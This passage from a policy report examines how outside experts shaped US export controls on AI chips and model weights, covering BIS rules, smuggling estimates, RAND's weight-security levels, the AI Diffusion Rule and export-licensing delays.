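BIS also credited outsiders with helping to define TPP. Commenters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry, so two companies could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed and wrote that it had "worked closely" with ISTAC on the new technical note. Elsewhere in the rule, it said it had "engaged extensively" with its advisory committees to revise the limits in 3A090. These statements are the best evidence that outside experts helped to shape the numbers in a chip rule, and the experts came from a committee of industry and government representatives. BIS did not say whether ISTAC suggested measuring density or helped choose 5.92 as the limit.

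It is much less clear who persuaded BIS to drop the interconnect test. BIS's summary of the comments covers six topics on 3A090, and none of them includes a warning that a chip with slower links could escape the rule. One commenter asked for a clearer definition of the interconnect measure. BIS replied that it was keeping the measure in the revised 3A090, but the revised text doesn't contain it. The reply may have been left over from an earlier draft.

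BIS gave a general explanation for tightening the limits. It said it had learned from "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community" that chips outside the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It named no authors and did not list congressional testimony. If the university group had published its paper on slow connections in early 2023, it could fairly claim that BIS had used evidence of that kind, but it could not show that anyone at BIS had read the paper.

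In one case, a commenter warned that Chinese companies could get round the 2022 controls by renting computing power in other countries. BIS replied that it shared the concern, and asked cloud companies and others what it should do. Its rule on remote access took effect three years later, in November 2026. BIS had also seen press or research reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad, so it might have acted without the comment.

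Industry had less success when it asked BIS to control fewer products. One commenter wanted to exempt computers containing a single controlled chip, unless someone had put the chip there to avoid the licence requirement. BIS refused because it thought exporters would use the exemption to evade the controls. It also refused to narrow its rules on foreign products made with American technology. The comments made the rule easier to apply, but BIS controlled more chips in 2023 than in 2022 and required licences for more countries.

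### Counting smuggled chips

A limit on chips is only useful if BIS can stop people from smuggling them, and outside researchers have tried to estimate how many get through. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted a response to the 2023 rule titled *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR*. It estimates that by 2025 buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle between thousands and tens of thousands of chips a year.

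This was a forecast of what smugglers could do if they tried and BIS did not significantly change its enforcement. The researchers took the figure from an October 2023 paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. That paper built on a study of smuggling routes and quantities that Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, published the same month. BIS also released its second chip rule that month, so neither publication could have influenced the rule unless officials saw the work in advance.

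The estimate's policy implications depend on what the buyers want to build. According to CNAS, a developer at the time needed thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips to train a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost, but only tens to hundreds to train a specialised model, such as one for writing code or predicting protein sequences. Smuggling on the estimated scale could therefore supply many specialised projects, including some with military uses, even if it supplied too few chips for a leading general-purpose model. The researchers also said that developers could train some specialised models fairly cheaply on gaming chips, which BIS did not control. They doubted that BIS could ever write a definition that fully separated gaming chips from data-centre chips.

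To make smuggling harder, they suggested grouping countries by the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. They also wanted a chip registry with random inspections. BIS has few inspectors, but a small random sample can reveal a lot. If a registry lists 10,000 chips and smugglers have taken 2 per cent of them, inspectors who ask to see 150 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This only works if the registry is complete and inspectors can tell chips apart, so that an owner can't show them the same one twice.

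Parts of these proposals resemble what BIS did later. The November 2026 rule, for example, singles out five countries for licences and requires monthly reports on some exempt shipments. The reports would give BIS some of the information a registry would hold, but they would not follow a chip after its first sale. The resemblance is weak evidence that the proposals influenced BIS. It extended its licence requirements to more countries in October 2023, partly because of smuggling, before the researchers sent their comment. According to GAO, BIS was still working through the comments on the October 2023 rule a year later.

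Other researchers proposed location verification, in which the chip helps to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If Selat's chips in Malaysia answered a server in Singapore that quickly, they could not be in mainland China. A slow reply would prove nothing, since the network might be busy, and a chip that is switched off can't reply. The check also wouldn't reveal a Chinese tenant using the chips over the internet.

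Location verification soon reached Congress and the White House. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. Several think tanks had published versions of it by then, so it is hard to credit any one paper. BIS's own guidance, issued in May 2025, was more traditional and gave exporters a list of warning signs and checks to make on their customers.

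### What outsiders cannot see

Officials can reasonably object to relying on outside research because researchers lack most of the relevant data. They don't see intelligence about Chinese buyers, companies rarely show them sales records, and licence applications are confidential. BIS cited this confidentiality when a commenter on the 2022 rule asked it to include pending applications, intended refusals and conditional approvals in any licensing figures it released. A researcher may therefore recommend a measure that officials know has already failed, and the officials may not be free to tell her.

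Outside researchers can defend their work by pointing out that other people can check it, which is a good defense when the question is about chips. Anyone with the text of the 2022 rule and Nvidia's specifications could have worked out that the rule wouldn't cover a chip with the A100's processor and slower links. BIS had intelligence and help from government scientists and company engineers, and it still published the rule with that gap.

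The answer is less convincing for smuggling. Another researcher can check the reasoning behind the CNAS estimate and see how the total changes with different assumptions, but can't count the smuggled chips. The top of the estimate's range is about ten times the bottom, and a more careful calculation from the same public information might not narrow it much. BIS could help without naming any company by publishing how many chips its inspectors asked to see abroad and how many were missing.

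## What have outside experts contributed to protecting model weights?

Copying a model's weights, unlike smuggling a chip, leaves nothing missing, so outside experts have focused mostly on preventing theft. Their best-known contribution is a shared vocabulary of security levels. When an AI company promises security level 3 (SL3) rather than just "strong security", a regulator can look up which attackers its defences are meant to stop.

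RAND, a non-profit research organisation, set out the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which it funded with gifts from supporters. It had published an interim version in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Sella Nevo, one of the researchers, who thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years.

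RAND concentrated on weights because they hold most of what a developer pays for. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because an engineer can memorize the design, but the weights of a leading model run to terabytes and take time to move.

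### How RAND built the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, or 31 according to their conclusion. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent experts and former AI company employees, and two specialised in insider threats. Nearly half worked for companies whose defences the levels would describe, but they were also the people who knew how such companies run.

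RAND sorted attackers by their skills and resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the class below it can. The researchers then listed ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

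The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded anyone who called an attack infeasible despite known cases of it.

RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each defence belonged to. If a method scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it first appeared at SL4. Eight methods were out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook all eight. RAND adjusted the levels further after more rounds of expert comment.

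### Thirty-eight ways to steal a file

The final list has 38 attack methods in nine groups. Four of the groups, with 15 methods, are routine concerns in computer security. They cover running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and getting round that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. The experts mostly agreed about these.

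Another group has five methods specific to AI. In one, the attacker trains an imitation of the model on its answers, without touching the original file. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible these methods were.

The remaining 18 methods go well beyond ordinary hacking. Seven involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five work through people, for example by bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired. Three go through suppliers, and three use eavesdropping or other ways of reaching well-isolated equipment. Opinions varied most on these four groups, partly because academics study them less and fewer attackers can use them.

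Strong defenses against one group of attackers do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even if a developer has excellent software security, an employee in debt may steal its weights for money.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop. It suggests minimum protections for each level, which include all the protections for the levels below.

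| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, a watch on copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
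| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely separate network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND's definitions are cautious. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" standard operations by OC4 attackers, who RAND says can mount more than 100 operations a year. If a developer's defences had a 98 per cent chance of stopping any single attempt, attackers who made 20 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

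RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. It thought that to get there, companies would probably need help from national security agencies and more research on how to serve customers from a model secured at that level.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about the details of SL3, and disagreed about almost everything in SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 protections would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A government that requires SL3 is therefore relying on something close to professional consensus, but SL4 and SL5 are RAND's best compromise between experts who disagreed.

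### Moving from SL3 to SL4

Suppose Halden, a fictional AI developer, has reached SL3 with a model whose weights take up two terabytes. It keeps the weights on dedicated machines in a few places. Three hundred employees can use them, but only through software designed to make copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need a second person's approval. An elite outside team tests its defences. Halden now believes that a foreign intelligence service wants the model and decides to move to SL4.

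Much of the work is on hardware. At SL3, Halden could trust well-designed software to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At SL4, it has to assume the attacker knows of flaws in that software, so the limit must be physically built into the equipment. Every connection to the outside also needs specialised hardware. RAND warns that this may change how a data centre is set up. If Halden's next data centre is half built, it may have to refit the building or wait for the one after.

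Halden also needs confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so a company that started then would have had to wait for its suppliers.

The burden on staff is harder to see in a budget. Employees must work on locked-down devices that run only approved applications, and leave their own devices outside. Some actions have to wait for a review. If each of the 300 loses two hours a week, Halden loses 600 hours a week, the working time of 15 people. It could give fewer people access, and some of RAND's experts insisted that weights are not secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others said that such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.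 Better interfaces make it easier to reduce access, since a researcher who can run an experiment through a safe tool doesn't need broader access.

Halden must also hire people with experience of intelligence agencies, test employees' integrity from time to time, vet its investors, and let its security team refuse requests from the rest of the company. RAND does not estimate the cost of these measures, but it says that costs rise steeply from one level to the next and that some measures could take years. It generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, but a company in a hurry should start the slowest items early. For Halden, those are the data centre and the hardware.

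### The AI Diffusion Rule

Less than a year after RAND's report, the US government tried to attach security conditions to the export of weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by US rules.

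BIS gave two reasons for being so strict. A single diversion could do extreme damage, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. And once the weights leaked, it would be hard to stop them from spreading.

Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could send weights to their own facilities in most of the world without a licence if those facilities met certain security conditions. The rule also left customers free to use a model over the internet.

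The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in a supplement to the regulations that listed requirements for data centres. Facilities holding controlled weights had to meet the requirements on general security, AI-specific security and staff. For example, a data centre could have no windows around its core servers, and needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the general security requirements every year.

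The most unusual condition limited how fast data could leave. For every interface that gave access to the weights, the company had to work out what output rate the interface needed and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

For Halden's two-terabyte model, the six-month line works out at about 127 kilobytes per second:

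2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

An internal monitoring tool that needs 10 kilobytes per second falls well below this, since copying the weights at that rate would take more than six years. A public chat service is far above it. If 10,000 people each receive 200 bytes of text per second, the total is two megabytes per second, enough to copy all the weights in under 12 days. Halden could still run the service, but only through an interface that gives users only answers.

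### Did BIS use RAND's work?

Several of BIS's conditions have a counterpart in RAND's levels:

| Subject | BIS's conditions | Nearest RAND measure |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Devices that no other organisation uses | Dedicated devices (SL3) |
| Access | A narrow interface wherever extraction could take six months or less | Restricted software interfaces (SL3) |
| Output rate | Limits matched to each interface's legitimate needs | Limits enforced by hardware (SL4) |
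| General standard | FedRAMP High, the strictest federal tier for cloud services, plus nine further controls | FedRAMP High (SL4) |
| Insiders | A programme to detect and manage insider threats | An insider-threat programme (SL3), a more advanced one (SL4) |
| Protection during use | No specific condition | Confidential computing (SL4) |
| Layers of defence | Several, with no number given | Two (SL3) or four (SL4) |

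Together, the conditions fall between SL3 and SL4. A facility could have met them all without the hardware limits that Halden had to install, so meeting the conditions would not have guaranteed protection against a leading state-backed group.

BIS did not cite RAND. BIS's conditions refer to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the FedRAMP programme, and guidance from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. In the introduction to the rule, BIS credits technical experts "from across the U.S. government" and names no outside researchers.

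Most of the overlap proves little, because RAND drew on the same government standards and any competent official might have chosen FedRAMP High. The output limits are better evidence because they were not settled practice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were very useful or both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, so someone in government had to take a side.

RAND also had contact with the White House. Its report thanks Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, among the experts who contributed. She or her staff could have passed the report's ideas to the people drafting the rule, and so influenced its conditions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

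### What happened to the rule

Companies never had to meet the conditions. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, eight months before the January 2026 deadline for complying with those on facilities holding weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement when it announced the decision.

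The notice took much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) retitled the rule's entry on its regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but an agenda entry has no legal effect. By then the bureau had received 67 public comments on the rule and no longer intended to enforce it. The security conditions were still in the regulations in late August 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*).

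BIS made the repeal formal in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which removed 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* confirms. The CustomsMobile copy dates from August, so it can't show whether BIS kept any of the supplement's general data-centre requirements. BIS had reason to keep some, because its programme for approving foreign data centres began in October 2024, before the diffusion rule.

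### Where else the levels turned up

European drafters used RAND's scale most explicitly. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, called for developers of the riskiest models to reach at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final code, published that July, defines the goal by type of attacker instead. Developers that sign it must plan for non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. That is close to RAND's third class, and given the earlier draft, the idea almost certainly came from RAND.

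RAND had also designed the levels to fit the safety policies that AI companies were writing for themselves. The companies promised stronger security for more capable models, but in 2024 RAND found that their policies had no concrete plans for it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 adopted RAND's scale and recommended protections from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do.

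Anthropic uses its own scale, and its "ASL-3" is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, while RAND's SL3 does cover insiders.

In its defence authorisation act for 2026, the United States Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft as well as tampering. Developers that want military contracts have a reason to comply, but the framework does not apply to models the department doesn't buy.

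The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the most obvious place in government for civilian work on weights. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it was supposed to help decide which closed models were weak enough to fall outside 4E091. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked CAISI and several security agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. In its best-known evaluation that year, CAISI tested what models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek could do and how easily attackers could misuse them. That kind of test does not show how well a developer protects its weights.

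Since 2025, another group of specialists, the SL5 Task Force, has been working out what developers would need to build to reach SL5. Data centres take years to plan, so a company that starts only when it needs SL5 will probably be too late.

### Can an export rule stop a thief?

On this view, 4E091 would have burdened law-abiding developers while doing nothing to stop the people most likely to steal a model, because spies do not apply for licences.

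Developers legally store copies of their models in many places, and each copy is another target for thieves. BIS argued that sending weights to any foreign country raised the risk of theft, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. BIS's rule would have given thieves fewer and harder targets by limiting where companies could keep copies and setting conditions for those facilities. An employee who took weights abroad without a licence would also have broken export law, which might deter employees but would be unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

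Export law can protect model weights abroad, but a government that wants to protect them at home needs another law or a contract. The export rule's conditions on foreign storage would not have applied to a developer that kept all its weights in Virginia, however poor its security, because it would not have been exporting anything. The rule also exempted employees of American and partner-country companies from the licence requirement for foreign nationals, even though RAND's experts considered insiders a significant risk. Customers could still use models over the internet, so the rule did not prevent anyone from training an imitation on the models' answers.

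### How long does a threshold last?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the computing they need halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later. The newer model would be just as capable, but its weights would fall outside the control.

BIS knew that the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough measure of what the model can do. It chose this measure because more computing generally makes for a better model, and because developers decide how much to use before training begins, so they would know in advance whether the control applied. A test for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

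The rule's effective threshold could adjust automatically, but only upward. It would have risen as open models improved, because the rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence. The exemption would have kept BIS from controlling a model's weights when anyone could download a better model.

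The threshold had no similar downward adjustment. A small, efficient model that outperformed every open one would have stayed outside the control until BIS lowered the threshold. BIS planned to review its chip export limits every year but made no such commitment for the weights threshold. The objection is therefore sound, although it supports revising the threshold regularly more than having none. RAND's levels go out of date more slowly because they describe attackers, but the protections listed under each level will also go out of date, and RAND expected the AI-specific ones to change quickly.

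### Who checks?

There is no public record of an independent body certifying that any AI developer has reached a particular RAND security level. RAND did not create a certificate, and it says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also says that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial.

Companies can get certificates for some parts of model-weight security. An accredited assessor can confirm that a cloud service meets FedRAMP High, for example, but that is one of dozens of items at SL4. The certificate doesn't cover whether Halden built its output limits into hardware or has four independent layers of defence. The annual assessments in the diffusion rule would have been closer to a full check of weight security, because they covered facilities where companies kept controlled weights. BIS dropped the rule before the first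 assessment was due.

RAND later addressed this gap in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven systems for enforcing security in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such systems work less well when leadership, requirements, checking or enforcement is weak.

They propose three ways to build such a system for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create a new institute within the Commerce Department that could inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. In another, the government would buy AI only from developers that had an outside assessor audit their security. The third would leave certification to an industry consortium, which would also use outside auditors and publish a register of approved companies.

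Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest system to be the most secure and to cost companies the most. The consortium would cost companies less, but it might set easy standards to attract members. They rate self-regulation with some government help lowest for security.

All of these options are harder to carry out because a developer can't publish a full account of its defences without helping attackers. The public would have to trust an inspector who had seen those defences. For now, an official who hears that a company is at SL3 has only the company's word and whatever she can learn by asking technical questions and understanding the answers.

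## Can training and lent experts make up for a shortage of licensing staff?

A licensing officer can check a buyer's claims about 800 chips only if she has the time and knows what to ask. BIS has few licensing officers, and many of the most experienced have left since 2024. Outside experts can help by teaching the officers who remain or by taking a government post for a year or two. How much either helps depends on why licences are slow.

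### An office that did not grow

Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes the rules and reviews licence applications, had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO. BIS's budget roughly doubled over the same period, but of the 182 positions BIS added, 104 were for a new office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains and 76 were for enforcement.

Meanwhile, the number of applications BIS processed rose by 53 per cent, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. That is about 114 applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023, though many people in those positions do other work. Requests to classify a product fell by a third, so rising demand does not explain any delays in classification.

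BIS's figures leave out how long each task takes. A request to export hunting rifles and one for Northfield's order of 100 AI servers each count as one application, although the second may take many more hours and need an officer with different expertise.

BIS also has no long-term plan for how many people it needs or what they should know. In 2016 it completed an assessment meant to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. Officials could not confirm whether anyone had used it, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In March 2024 BIS wrote another assessment calling for more technical experts and enforcement staff, but BIS did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. Officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead.

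In a June 2025 report, GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. That December the department told GAO it did not intend to respond further to any of the report's four recommendations, and in May 2026 it had no progress to report on the plan. A university that wanted to design a course for BIS would therefore have no workforce plan to work from.

### Who has left

Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left by April 2026, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The reporters counted departures using LinkedIn profiles, BIS's website and interviews, so their total is approximate. Federal personnel data show that BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024.

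At least 15 of those who left were licensing officers, according to people familiar with the bureau. The director responsible for semiconductor licences also left, and ten of Export Administration's twelve most senior posts changed hands. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026), four former officials said BIS had lost up to 50 skilled people in 18 months, including its main expert on chips.

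All four spoke anonymously, and a person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. Even if that is true, they took their knowledge with them. Eileen Albanese, who ran BIS's Office of National Security Controls until early 2025, now works for a law firm, where exporters can pay for the expertise she used to provide to BIS. The firm's website credits her with a key role in developing the AI chip rules.

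More money will not necessarily replace the missing licensing staff. Congress gave BIS 23 per cent more for fiscal year 2026, but set most of the increase aside for enforcement. For 2027 BIS has asked for another $215 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). That would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers to it. Those engineers could help catch smugglers, but they would not review licence applications.

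### Why the averages differ

People who say that licensing has slowed usually compare the 38-day average of 2023 with one of two later figures, 62 days or 76. These later figures measure different things:

| Average | Licences covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | All | Fiscal year 2023 |
| 60 days | All | Calendar year 2024 |
| 62 days | All | Calendar year 2025 |
| 76 days | Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | First half of 2025 |

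The 62-day average comes from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* and covers about 30,500 applications, for everything from firearms to supercomputers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected the 76-day figure from its members, which include Intel and AMD. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips going to allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure covers a small group of unusually sensitive exports, which probably take longer to license than the rest.

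The 60-day average for 2024 gets less attention than it deserves. Nearly all the increase since 2023 had happened by then, before the departures of 2025 and before the present leadership arrived. (The 2023 figure is for a fiscal year, which ended that September, but this makes little difference to the comparison.)

The departures may still have done more harm than the two-day rise in 2025 suggests. The average covers only applications BIS has processed, not those still waiting. An office that finishes eight of ten applications in 30 days each and leaves the other two untouched for a year would have an average of 30 days for that year. BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, and the number still waiting at the end of 2025 would be a better measure of the delays than the average.

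Exporters report very long waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed them between January and March 2026 for its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question about waiting times, 56 per cent said their licences took more than 180 days on average, and a third said more than 300. Only 22 per cent reported averages within the 90 days the regulations allow.

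Only 31 people gave substantive answers to the survey, nearly all of them from large firms and about two-thirds from the chip industry. Trade associations distributed it, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, but there were only 20 companies in the first group and seven in the second.

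Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* describes a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. The survey had 31 respondents, and some questions drew only 20 or 21 answers. Two-thirds had licence applications pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. Most said BIS used to decide comparable applications in one to three months.

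Both groups of respondents want faster licences, and some companies may have answered both surveys. The results are good evidence that some large exporters have waited a very long time, but they cannot show how common such waits are among the 30,500 applications BIS processed.

### Four explanations for the delays

Staff losses are the simplest explanation, since a smaller staff can review fewer applications. Bloomberg's sources also said that soon after the Trump administration took office, BIS told licensing officers to stop processing all applications, and that the order was still in force in March 2025. The evidence for this is one person's account and photographs of an officer's written procedures. Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause, although a person familiar with the bureau disputed that account of the meeting.

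The 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025 slowed reviews at Commerce and the other departments. The chip industry's 76-day average covers only the first half of that year, so the shutdown can't explain it. Companies also filed 15 per cent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to the same person, so the shutdown can't account for the whole fall in the number of licences processed.

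The last possible explanation for the backlog is that senior officials insist on making the final decisions themselves. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did, and that Lutnick often wanted the last word. BIS handles more than 100 licences a day, and if Kessler spent three minutes on each of 100, he would need five hours. The person familiar with the bureau said that leaders had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended the "hands-on approach" as an end to rubber-stamping.

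Some companies in the CSIS survey said their applications, mainly for China, seemed to be stuck at final approval while BIS waited for guidance from its leaders. Teaching licensing officers more about chips will not speed up applications they have already finished reviewing.

None of these explanations accounts for the rise from 38 to 60 days, which came earlier. GAO's audit suggests possible causes, including closer scrutiny of exports to China and disputes between departments, but GAO did not measure how many days each added.

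In a July 2026 letter to BIS, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether reduced staffing was the reason for longer licensing times and whether Kessler or Lutnick was reviewing applications personally. BIS could help settle the matter by publishing how long applications spend at each stage, as CSIS has recommended. If most of the time passes before anyone assigns an officer, BIS needs more officers, but if it passes after the departments have agreed, the delay lies with senior officials.

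A 2025 law requires BIS to report some licence applications to Congress each year. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) expected the reporting to lengthen reviews of those applications at first. He thought BIS, which he called "chronically understaffed", might then use the attention from Congress to ask for more resources.

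### What an officer needs to know

Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, as Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security (BIS) Licenses Under The Export Administration Regulations* explains. Judging each of these now takes more expertise for AI chips.

A licensing officer can no longer tell from the buyer's address alone, for example, which policy applies. In May 2026 guidance, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China or another listed country, wherever the company itself is, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. The officer may have to trace the ownership of Selat's tenant through several holding companies.

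The November 2026 rule added questions about who designed a chip. A factory abroad now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized", which Holland & Knight point out companies based in Israel can't do. The rule has also created new work. According to the Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Samsung and TSMC, which make chips for other companies, stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences.

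Officers must usually judge all this from documents. Before deciding, BIS can send someone to visit the buyer and confirm that the company is genuine and the application is accurate, as Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 54 of these pre-licence checks, roughly one for every 560 applications it processed that calendar year. It made 1,786 checks after goods had shipped.

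With some engineering knowledge, an officer can catch problems that a document check alone would miss. Each of Northfield's eight-chip servers draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100 of them need about a megawatt, before cooling. Suppose Selat's contract with the local electricity company gives the building only 400 kilowatts, enough for at most 40 servers. The other 60 might be for an extension that Selat hasn't mentioned, or might be going to someone else. The officer can't tell which from the contract, but she knows what to ask and has a good reason to request one of the scarce visits.

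### What a course might cover

The following five-day course is an illustration of what such an officer could usefully learn. It does not describe an existing programme.

| Day | Subject | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips and classification | Calculate processing performance and density from a manufacturer's data sheet |
| 2 | Data centres | Compare an order with the site's power, cooling and network, and decide whether two sites are linked |
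| 3 | AI workloads | Judge whether a declared use needs a cluster of the size and design requested |
| 4 | Buyers and intermediaries | Trace a tenant to its ultimate parent and write instructions for a pre-licence check |
| 5 | Licence conditions | Draft a condition that an inspector can verify, then let another team try to get round it |

The first day matters because a small mistake can change a decision. An officer who calculated TPP from the doubled speed that chip makers often advertise would score each of Northfield's chips at about 32,000 instead of 16,000. The tenant's half of the new servers would then come to 12.8 million TPP instead of 6.4 million, and would seem to exceed the 12 million limit by itself. She might spend weeks on a problem that didn't exist and never look at the tenant's servers at Selat's other site, which do put the tenant over the limit if the sites are linked.

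A working data-centre engineer could teach the second day better than a lawyer. The fourth day needs an investigator, and the fifth needs someone who has tried to hide a computing job from the people running the machines. A university computer science department is unlikely to have all three.

### Who does the teaching

BIS trains its own staff, and new licensing officers learn much of the job from experienced colleagues. When a director with 20 years of casework leaves, the office loses someone who can train new officers as well as review cases.

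The Energy Department's national laboratories are the main source of technical teaching elsewhere in the US government. Their scientists have long taught officials to recognise goods that could be used in nuclear, chemical or missile programmes and to assess licence applications for such goods. Much of this teaching is for foreign governments. Several laboratories also run supercomputers with thousands of AI chips, so their engineers could teach the data-centre part of the course from experience.

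Universities and research institutes do similar work:

- The University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security teaches officials and companies about controls on sensitive trade.
- The University at Albany has helped other governments to write export-control laws and train the people who apply them.
- The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, teaches the subject through its James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.
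- King's College London set up Project Alpha to help companies and governments stop illicit purchases for weapons programmes.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies dual-use controls and has trained officials abroad.

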